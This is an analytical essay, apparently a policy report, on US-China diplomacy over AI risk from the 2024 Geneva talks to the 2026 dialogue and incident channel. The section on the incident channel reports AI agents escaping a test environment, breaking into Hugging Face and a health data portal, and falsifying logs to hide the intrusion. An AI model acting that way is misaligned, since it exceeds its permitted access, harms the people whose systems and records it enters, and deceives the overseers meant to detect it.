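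The difference in bargaining position is the best documented of the four, since the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's memory of the meeting. It also caused much of the difference in agendas. The Americans could treat chips as a separate matter because only the Chinese side was short of them.

### Why the Chinese side behaved as it did

Center says Beijing was not interested in the risk. Sullivan's explanation is more sympathetic. He says the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans of the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They therefore found talk of extreme risks "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through their economy. Sullivan did not lead the delegation and was speaking about Chinese thinking in general, but he had agreed with Wang Yi on the timing of the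 talks and had good reason to follow them.

Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He says Chinese technologists watch American laboratories closely, and that Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, impressed many of them "to the point of despair". But the reaction of engineers in 2026 is weak evidence of what a director-general in the Foreign Ministry believed two years earlier, when models were much less capable. Sullivan's version seems more likely for the Chinese delegates, though the engineers who advised their ministries may have known better.

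Neither man's account implies that Beijing ignored AI risk altogether. Geopolitechs reported in 2024 that some Chinese experts thought their country was ahead of the United States in regulating AI. Chinese companies already had legal duties to watermark AI output, check the legality of their training data and evaluate the safety of their models. Congress had passed no comparable law, and the United States relied on voluntary commitments from companies and an executive order whose future depended on the coming election. According to the analyst, both the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence that Washington intended to regulate AI or could do so. Someone who held that view would not have seen an American delegation offering to explain its voluntary commitments as the side that took safety more seriously.

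The analyst separated "general safety risks", such as false information and breaches of privacy, from "existential risks", by which he meant mainly the use of AI to make or control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He thought concrete research was still needed to prove that the existential risks were real. A delegate who agreed with him could have sincerely called the American worries academic.

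Protocol explains why Yang led the Chinese delegation. The talks came out of a meeting between the two presidents, so the Americas department would probably have led whatever the subject was. Beijing could choose to be represented by a technical ministry, as it did when it sent a vice minister of science to Bletchley, but that was a conference of 28 countries, not the follow-up to a summit with the American president. Protocol does not explain, however, why Yang's team turned so quickly to export controls.

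Beijing also lacked an obvious body to send. The American and British governments had each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models, but in May 2024 China had no equivalent. When a group of governments formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November, China was not among its first members, as MacCarthy and Schonander note. Several Chinese agencies shared responsibility for AI, so a delegation drawn from many of them is roughly what one would expect. A reader of Geopolitechs commented at the time that neither government had a clear process for coordinating its agencies on advanced AI. If nobody on the Chinese side could answer detailed questions about testing, the lack of an institute can explain why. But Beijing could have set one up sooner, or brought in academics as advisers, if it had thought the subject urgent.

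Chinese commentators put more weight on the American terms. These ruled out technical cooperation and bargaining over chips, so Beijing was invited only to describe its policies, hear about American ones and listen to criticism. According to Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts cared above all about their country's right to develop AI and how far the export controls would go. Experts quoted in Global Times said that China was open to cooperation and that American conduct was undermining it. Global Times is a state newspaper and was unlikely to print much else, but the underlying facts come from the American briefing. In June 2024, China-US Focus predicted that Washington would keep its export controls and might also restrict Chinese access to proprietary American AI models.

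In the Chinese view, it was the Americans who had mixed safety with competition. They wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while banning the sale of the chips China would need to build it, and then called it a distraction when the Chinese mentioned the chips. A week after the meeting, RSIS made the related point that nobody can fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship.

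The argument has force, but it is overstated as an excuse for the Chinese delegation. Beijing knew the terms and still sent a delegation, which could have protested about the controls and still spent several hours on the risks of frontier AI. The American participants say it did not want to. American officials may also have ruled out discussing chips in advance because they expected the Chinese to raise little else.

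These explanations mostly complement one another. Protocol and the lack of a Chinese AI safety institute explain much of the difference in whom the two sides sent. US export controls, and Washington's refusal to discuss easing them, explain why Beijing insisted on bringing them up. None of this explains why the Chinese officials dismissed the risk of runaway AI, and the simplest explanation is that they did not find the danger convincing.

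### Reading motive from the mismatch

Yang's leadership of the delegation is poor evidence of China's motives, because Beijing would probably have chosen him whether it wanted limits on AI, access to chips or just a calmer relationship. The push on export controls shows what the delegation put first, but not what else Beijing wanted. Beijing would have raised the controls if it cared only about chips, but it could also have hoped for international limits on AI and seen the controls as the more immediate threat.

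The Chinese delegation's dismissal of runaway AI is more informative. It counts against the idea that Beijing was eager for limits on the most advanced systems in May 2024, at least if the officials in Geneva reflected their leaders' views. It also fits poorly with the idea that Beijing was using safety talks to slow the Americans down. American companies were ahead, so their own fears about frontier AI were the best available argument for slowing them down. A delegation trying to do that should have encouraged those fears, or at least asked what Washington intended to do about them.

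The Chinese delegation's apparent indifference fits better with a wish to get the chip controls lifted, though not perfectly. If Beijing hoped to trade safety commitments for chips, it needed the Americans to believe that it could deliver something on safety. On the other hand, seeming indifferent to a deal could have helped it get more in return. Remler's suspicion that the Chinese knew more than they admitted would fit that tactic. But no public account of the meeting describes a Chinese offer to trade, and a delegation that was simply unpersuaded by the American worries would have behaved the same way.

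By September 2026 Center himself saw changes on the Chinese side. He told WVIA that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously, that the leadership spoke somewhat more openly about safety, and that having several capable models had given China confidence. Interest in the risks and Beijing's bargaining position had both grown stronger, so it is hard to tell whether a lack of interest or a weak position had held the delegation back in Geneva. Suspicion of American motives persisted, though. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster was still warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. One such account does not represent the whole leadership. But if the suspicion had only been an excuse for not caring about the risks, it should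 have weakened as more people in China came to care about them.

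## The nuclear statement of 2024 and the lapse of the talks

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, six months after Geneva and eleven days after Donald Trump won the American election. They agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the only joint position the two presidents took on a specific danger from AI. Their governments had agreed that summer to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, but it never took place.

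### The wording

Both governments published the nuclear commitment in the same words: "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders "affirmed" this need in the White House readout and "stressed" it in the main Chinese one, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Neither sentence mentions AI, though the lines around it do. Xinhua, the state news agency, made the meaning explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), which uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI".

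The American readout contains two more commitments. The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and they stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout has the nuclear sentence but omits both commitments, although Beijing had agreed to them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a second text by the ministry's spokesperson, contains both in nearly the same words as the American readout. The ministry posted it about three and a half hours after the main readout, going by the times on its website.

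Each side seems to have made concessions on wording. Washington had stressed "advanced" AI systems at Woodside and before Geneva, but its Lima readout refers only to "AI systems". The readout also mentions promoting "AI for good for all", which is close to the title of a plan Beijing had published in September. "Prudent and responsible" was also a Chinese expression. Camp and Bachman quote Chinese delegates who used it about military technology when declining to sign an international declaration. Beijing accepted the references to risk and safety that had been missing from its account of Woodside.

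### Where the statement came from

Sources disagree about whether the statement came out of the Geneva talks. Camp and Bachman treat it as the culmination of the official dialogue on AI, and both governments wrote in their readouts that the leaders were building on that dialogue. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, seems to treat the two as separate efforts. He describes the statement first and then adds that diplomats and experts "had also met" in Geneva, without significant results. A New York Times report from the time of Woodside, quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, supports him. In that report, Biden's aides said that the governments had set up no formal talks on AI in nuclear command systems and that Sullivan would keep discussing the subject with Wang Yi.

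The dates also suggest a separate channel. Sullivan writes that the sentence took "more than a year" to negotiate, though a month later, in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he said "nearly a year". The Woodside and Lima meetings were a year and a day apart, so he may have included the preparations for Woodside in the first figure but not the second. Either way, the negotiation began well before the delegations met in Geneva, and neither delegation included anyone from a defence ministry.

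The Geneva talks may still have helped. According to Camp and Bachman, American officials had hoped that China would make the nuclear pledge as an early result of the talks, and The Japan Times reported that the danger came up there. Most likely, Sullivan and Wang negotiated the sentence, and the Geneva talks gave the Americans another chance to press for it.

Before the Woodside summit, experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought Beijing was receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command. One former official predicted that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit". Sullivan replies that no agreement with the Chinese government on serious security matters is easy. He says Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with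 Washington meant departing from Moscow's position.

Sullivan is describing the difficulty of his own achievement, but there is other evidence that Beijing was reluctant. At his briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference's text on military AI, which contained a similar commitment on nuclear weapons, and asked what had changed. Sullivan answered only that the two sides did not have the agreement at Woodside and now did, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

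Beijing may have objected to the Seoul document as a whole rather than to its nuclear sentence. It may also have preferred to agree a single line directly with the American president because this gave China equal standing with the United States, which joining a conference text would not. Neither government has confirmed either explanation.

### What the statement constrains

The statement did not change American policy, since the United States had made the same commitment in 2022 in a joint document with Britain and France. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* adds that a national security memorandum of October 2024 already barred AI from bypassing the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. China had not made this promise to Washington before, but there is no public sign that it planned to let a machine decide on a launch. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent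 risk of either country doing so.

MacCarthy and Schonander therefore describe the statement as less than a formal agreement. Each government decided to keep humans in control whether or not the other did, so the negotiators settled only the timing and context of an announcement. In a binding arms control treaty, by contrast, each side gives up something it might otherwise have built because the other side does the same.

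Nobody can check whether the two countries comply. The readouts don't provide for inspections or exchanges of information, and they don't define "human control". Sullivan writes that counting missiles and warheads is one thing and counting algorithms "quite another", since inspectors would also have to work out what an algorithm can do. Nuclear command systems would be especially hard to inspect, because they are among the secrets governments guard most closely.

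The commitment is also narrow, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Armed forces could use AI to analyse radar and satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way, or recommend a response. If such a system mistook something harmless for incoming missiles, and a president with a few minutes to decide believed the warning and ordered a launch, neither the Chinese nor the American commitment would be broken, because a human being would have made the decision. The separate sentence on military AI might apply to warning systems, but it is only a call for care.

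Sullivan had once hoped for a commitment that covered more than the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he suggests requiring a human "in the loop for command, control and deployment" of the weapons. According to Lawfare, the administration's aims at Woodside were too ambitious because the two countries had hardly discussed military AI. The sentence they agreed on a year later partly supports this view, since it left aside the harder questions about command and control.

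Sullivan defends the statement as a beginning. He told reporters in Lima that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. In his article he argues that the statement showed the two countries could manage risks together while competing. His argument has some merit. A leader who later wanted to automate a launch decision would have to break a public promise, and American officials now have a Chinese commitment to cite when they ask how Beijing keeps humans in control.

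These are good reasons for making the statement, but it does not limit AI development. Beijing gave up no capability that it is known to have wanted, so its agreement is weak evidence of whether it would accept limits on capabilities it does want. It also received no concessions on chips. Xi complained in Lima about the "small yard, high fences" policy, and Biden defended it. The dispute over export controls did not stop Beijing from agreeing to a safety measure, at least when the measure required it to give up almost nothing.

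### Arms control, military AI and the United Nations

The United States and China resumed talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), a Reuters report carried in Dawn, describes the talks as stalled at the time of the Lima meeting.

Beijing stayed in contact on AI, though. At the end of August, Wang and Sullivan met in Beijing and agreed to a second round of the talks begun in Geneva. Beijing evidently considered Taiwan reason enough to stop the arms control talks but not the AI talks. Arms control talks would have put pressure on China to explain or limit its growing nuclear arsenal, whereas the Americans had asked for no commitments in Geneva. This suggests that Beijing was more willing to suspend talks that might require concessions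 from it.

The two countries also continued some practical cooperation on nuclear risk. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), an American official said that in 2024 they had for the first time notified each other before launching intercontinental ballistic missiles. This measure is modest, but it is easier to check than a promise about algorithms, because a government knows whether it was warned before a launch.

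Beijing preferred broad principles on military AI in general to the documents that Washington supported. It had declined, without giving a detailed reason, to sign the American-led political declaration of November 2023, which commits governments to accountable military AI that complies with the laws of war. Camp and Bachman suggest that China did not want to limit its military options, but they read the Lima statement as a sign that it nevertheless has red lines. The statement's sentence on nuclear weapons supports that reading, but only for the most extreme use of military AI.

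The two governments found it easier to support each other at the United Nations. China had co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024 on safe and trustworthy AI, the General Assembly's first on the subject. In July the United States in turn co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in the use of AI. The Chinese ambassador publicly thanked the United States for its "positive role".

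On the press call before Lima, the American official said talks between the two governments had "paved the way" for this exchange of support. The Geneva meeting cannot explain China's support for the March resolution, which came two months earlier, though the contacts that followed Woodside may have helped. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and neither of these would have slowed anyone's research. China's support for the American resolution shows that Beijing would endorse American language on safety when doing so left it free to develop AI. The Chinese resolution also gave international backing to Beijing's demand, made since 2023, that countries behind in AI get more access to it.

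### Why there was no second round

The plan for a second round was vague from the start. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two men, in their talks of 27 and 28 August, agreed to hold it "at an appropriate time". Neither government's account of the Lima meeting mentions it.

Many of the Americans had also come away from Geneva dissatisfied, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, and Washington left China out of the AI safety institutes' meeting later that year. Disappointment may explain part of why nobody in Washington hurried to hold another round, but not all of it, since Sullivan agreed to a second round after Geneva. Another long delay was not by itself a sign of failure, because six months had passed between Woodside and the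 first round.

The American election then put the future of the dialogue in doubt. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) observed that new initiatives from a departing president have little value. The official on the press call said Washington wanted to keep channels with China working, "law enforcement and mil-mil [military-to-military] in particular", but did not single out AI. Asked in Lima whether Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan said he had received no assurances.

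Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem interested. Sullivan is a political opponent defending his own project, but the new administration's conduct is consistent with his account. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety and issued another that made American dominance in AI the goal. In February his vice president, JD Vance, warned at a summit in Paris that too much regulation could paralyse the technology's development. In April, Camp and Bachman noted that the administration had not yet commented on whether it would continue the talks.

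Competition with China also looked closer than it had at the time of the Geneva meeting. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose abilities surprised many people outside China. Sullivan says his staff had been following the company for more than a year. Camp and Bachman report that the release sharpened Washington's focus on competition. American officials could equally have treated it as a reason to talk to Beijing, since a country with capable models can cause accidents with them, but they did not do so in 2025.

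For most of that year, according to Geopolitechs, the two governments' dealings on AI concerned export controls on chips and computing power. In the autumn, Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chips and other components of AI systems. Each government could now withhold something essential, and both had an urgent dispute to settle before they turned to longer-term risks.

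Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Beijing's summary listed AI as a possible area of cooperation, alongside illegal immigration, telephone and online fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The American account concentrated on trade, rare earths and fentanyl. Neither side announced a second round of AI talks. According to Geopolitechs, AI safety clearly returned to the two countries' public agenda in the spring of 2026.

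The change of US administration best explains the gap. In August 2024 the Chinese government had agreed to another round, and after January 2025 the main obstacle was that the White House did not want one. So the lapse is poor evidence that Beijing had lost interest in AI safety. The August agreement does not show that Beijing cared much about the subject, however, because it set no date and committed Beijing to very little.

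The episode gave Chinese sceptics a better argument. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers fear that a later American government could abandon an agreement after China had made real concessions, or use it to accuse China of failing to comply. In 2025 a new administration dropped a dialogue that its predecessor had set up little more than a year before.

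## The dialogue agreed in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the idea of AI talks with Beijing after about fifteen months in office. On 24 April 2026, a Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Xi in May, according to Geopolitechs. The official said the two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors (groups such as terrorists and criminal gangs). Five months later the governments agreed on a new dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

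### Mythos and the fear of cyberattack

Geopolitechs saw Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic had announced that month, as an important reason for the change. Mythos can reportedly find flaws in software and quickly write attacks that exploit several in sequence. Anthropic said most of the flaws found were still unrepaired or not yet ready for disclosure, so it gave access only to its own researchers, a few partners and vetted security specialists. Singapore's cyber security agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure in the country and asked their boards to reassess their defences.

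Cyberattack was an easier subject for the two governments than the dangers the Americans had stressed in Geneva, because every government has experience of hackers, while a Chinese official might call runaway AI academic. The Americans were also as worried about criminals and terrorists as about China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told CNBC that Chinese models might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. If he was right, restricting access to American models would keep such tools away from criminals for a year at most, unless Chinese companies restricted theirs too. Geopolitechs adds a competitive reason for talks. If Washington made American companies submit their models for review before release, Chinese companies would catch up faster unless Beijing did the same.

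Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave this explanation some support in May. He mentioned the "step function jump" in power that came with Mythos, just before announcing that the two countries would talk. But he also said talks were possible because the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Mythos explains the change in Washington better than Beijing's willingness to take part. Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called for new official talks in January, three months before Anthropic announced the model.

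### The Beijing summit in May

Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not say what the dialogue would cover, when it would start or who would lead it.

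The White House had not yet announced anything, so the American account came from television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, he said it was "a little hard" to agree on them with a competitor, but a few sentences later said "we want to have some guardrails" (Geopolitechs prints both interviews).

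Bessent's aim was narrower than the Geneva agenda, but it would have required more of Beijing. In 2024 the Americans asked for no commitments. A protocol on non-state actors would commit each government to controlling what its companies release, which could affect Chinese companies more if they publish their best models for anyone to download. The Wall Street Journal had reported before the summit that the talks might cover attacks with "powerful open-source tools". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote during Trump's visit that the two countries should cooperate on cyberattacks and on reporting incidents, but that security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting open-source models. She also wanted any exchange to be mutual, and said China would not let itself be "folded passively" into risk assessments designed by the Americans.

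*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, includes Cai's comments and notes how much the presidents had left open. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda than Bessent's when he urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, which would have been mid-July at the latest, but they started in late September.

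Despite the delay, the governments were still preparing an AI dialogue around Xi's visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report of 21 July cited by Asia Times (2026). The protection of intellectual property was another main topic. Each side was telling its own public that the other needed the meeting more. Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans had asked for the talks because they feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, while Bessent said Washington was talking from strength.

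### The Washington summit in September

The first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met a delegation led by He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic talks with the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a short report, mostly about trade, with one sentence on AI that gives no details. Bessent later said that his side had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

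Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). It was the second, counting Geneva. The ministry may have meant the first under the May agreement, or it may have overlooked the Geneva meeting, which the Foreign Ministry had run.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement on an AI dialogue. The White House said in a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), that the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the two sides would set up a channel for "SI incidents". According to the Indian newspaper Mint, China's Foreign Ministry announced the same dialogue, timing and channel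 on 26 September but called the technology artificial intelligence throughout.

The White House said the two leaders "agreed to use the term" super intelligence. Trump made the weaker claim that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", so Beijing accepted the American name for American use and kept its own. The difference is probably harmless. In writing on AI safety, superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general. The 2026 term therefore sounds more dramatic but is less specific than "advanced" systems, whose risks Washington had insisted on in Geneva.

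The two announcements are closer in substance than those of 2024, when each government published its own list of subjects. Both now mention risks and benefits. The mention of benefits may help Beijing, because it gives Chinese negotiators a reason to bring up access to technology. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

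Trump said little in public that week to suggest such an agreement. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg observes that this let Beijing appear as the responsible party. But Xi was repeating a phrase from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and he proposed no rule to put it into practice. Bessent made the most specific proposal of the week, although Trump publicly opposed new guardrails.

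### What the incident channel would need

In September the governments agreed only to establish an incident channel, and on 10 November Bessent was still describing it as agreed rather than in use. Neither side has published rules for it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. How long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

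An AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks by itself on a computer, could escape an American company's test environment and get into the patient records of a hospital in Shanghai. This example is hypothetical, but similar breaches have been reported. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

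The company first has to notice the intrusion. The agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the hospital might discover it first. The company then has to tell Washington, and it has an obvious motive not to. Geopolitechs noted in May that the United States still had no unified federal AI law, though California had its own rules. Without a federal duty to report, Washington may learn of the incident from Beijing, which would defeat the purpose of the channel.

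If the company does report it, Washington has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent would probably be enough by itself, in which case Washington would warn Beijing at once. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington could stay silent if the agent had only read the records. With a low threshold, Washington would send many warnings and admit each time that an American company had lost control of its product, while a high threshold might delay the first warning until after the damage.

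The content of the message is also a problem, because the hospital needs to know how the agent got in and how to shut it out. If the agent used a flaw that nobody has repaired, the explanation would help protect the hospital but would also show Chinese intelligence how to enter every other system with the same flaw. Logs detailed enough to prove the intrusion was an accident would also reveal a good deal about an American model. Beijing would face the same difficulty if a Chinese agent got into an American hospital. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts already worry that joint evaluations of models could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese companies.

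Finally, Beijing has to believe the warning. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote in May that governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and she proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents four months before Bessent did. A prompt warning would make the claim of an accident more credible, since a government that had ordered the intrusion would rarely report it. But a government that expected to be caught could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. The unofficial talks on autonomous weapons ran into the same problem, and the remedy proposed there applies here too. The channel would work better if the two countries also told each other how they test AI models.

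Attacks by criminals may be easier to report, because neither government would have to admit a fault of its own. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes such deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research. She says anything affecting nuclear command or similarly critical systems should reach the two leaders quickly. Technical staff would then need a way to pass a warning upwards within minutes, and the published agreement does not mention one.

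### The chip rule of 16 November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

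Six days later, and three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not buy such chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

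China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rules, Global Times (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Beijing had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, and could retaliate by letting that suspension expire later in November.

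However, Beijing did not break off talks, as it had over Taiwan in 2024. Xi even went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and saw Trump as its best option. On that reading, Xi's restraint was mainly about chips and is weak evidence that Beijing valued the AI dialogue for its own sake.

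The rule also complicated Bessent's position. According to Bloomberg, his department and the State Department had helped draft it. Bessent therefore led the American side of the safety talks and was also responsible for part of the policy that Beijing most wanted changed. The Commerce Department had a similar double role in Geneva in 2024, but it did not lead the delegation.

### The Shenzhen meeting

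Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the same passage from Xinhua with "security risks" instead. The Chinese word was presumably *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

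Bessent reported a more specific result the following day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first part of his statement is broader, since a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles would violate it but probably not the second part. Later in the interview he used only the narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

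The Chinese account does not confirm either version. It includes Xi's general line on human control but does not mention armed forces, and it presents his words as a proposal to the United States, not as something the two countries had agreed. The United States had not published its own account when Bloomberg's report appeared on 20 November. The evidence for the agreement is therefore Bessent's description on television. He was at the meeting, so his account deserves some weight, but he was also presenting the trip as a success.

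Xi may have agreed and Beijing may have chosen not to publicise it. In Lima in 2024, the main Chinese readout omitted a commitment on military AI that a second text then included. It is also possible that Bessent took a general remark about human control as a promise about weapons. An agreement as Bessent worded it would go well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but neither government has published such an agreement, whereas both published the Lima sentence.

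BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish such guardrails. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting, in which he described a shared opinion rather than a decision. According to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which relies on Reuters, he said that he and Xi thought it was a good thing to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions.

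On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails, although Bloomberg reports that it promises greater cooperation on AI.

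This was a change from September, when Trump wanted to leave AI as it was. It doesn't contradict his speech at the United Nations, since a deal between two governments is not a set of global rules. A bilateral deal may suit Beijing less well. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts think an arrangement dominated by the two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries and its case for the UN as the main forum.

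### The exchange due by November

It is unclear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, and VOA reported that the next round was expected during or around the summit. The presidents discussed AI, with Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accompanying Trump. But no coverage up to 21 November describes a separate session between officials, so there is no list of participants to compare with Geneva's.

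The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, officials may have met without saying so, or the meeting may have been running late, with nine days of the month left. The silence is some evidence that no formal session had taken place, because Beijing did publicise another of the September agreements. The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. A formal AI session would have been at least as easy to announce, and both governments had an interest in showing results.

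Trump's promise of joint guardrails was the latest news as of 21 November. He and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, were also up for decision.

### How the new talks differ from Geneva

The leaders of the new talks are far more senior than those in Geneva. Chhabra, Center and Yang were officials below the rank of minister, while Bessent is a cabinet member and He Lifeng is a vice premier. Bessent and He are senior enough to make promises that the Geneva delegates could not. They also have much less time for AI, and on 20 September they had to fit it into a day of trade negotiations.

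On the Chinese side, responsibility for AI talks has moved, at least for now, from diplomats who manage the whole relationship to officials who manage its economic side. This could make bargaining easier, since the same two men discuss tariffs, investment and AI. Washington gave a list of excluded topics before Geneva. No such list is public for 2026, but both governments' conduct suggests that the chip controls are still not up for negotiation. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September, and the Americans tightened them two months later. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it none.

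Technical cooperation also still seems to be excluded, although this is a prediction experts made to VOA and neither government has confirmed it. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described comes closer to technical work than anything the Americans announced before Geneva. It would need professional model testers. The United States has them at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which has reportedly evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model, but nobody has said whether they will attend. The three participants named for 20 September were two trade negotiators and a finance minister, so on the public evidence the new talks have begun with less technical expertise than Geneva had.

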